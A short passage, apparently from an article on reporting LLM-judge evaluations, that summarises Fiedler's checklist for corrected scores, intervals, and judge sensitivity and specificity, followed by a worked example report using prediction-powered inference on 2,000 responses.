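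Fiedler's checklist asks researchers to state whether a score is raw or corrected, which method they used, how many responses people labelled, and whether the models shared those labels. The interval should account for uncertainty in both the judged and labelled sets. Researchers should also report sensitivity and specificity with their own intervals, and compare their sum across models. If the judge is weak or treats the models differently, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result. He and colleagues add that researchers should publish each person's ratings, so others can calculate a matched baseline, and keep people involved in judging disputed items.

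For the example of 2,000 responses, a short report could read: "We estimate that people would pass 61% of responses (95% interval: 56% to 67%). The judge graded 2,000 responses, and people rated another 200 from the same random sample. We used tuned prediction-powered inference. The judge passed 95% of the responses that people passed and failed 68% of those that people failed." The report should also mention that the last figure comes from only 80 responses and has a margin of error of about ten points.
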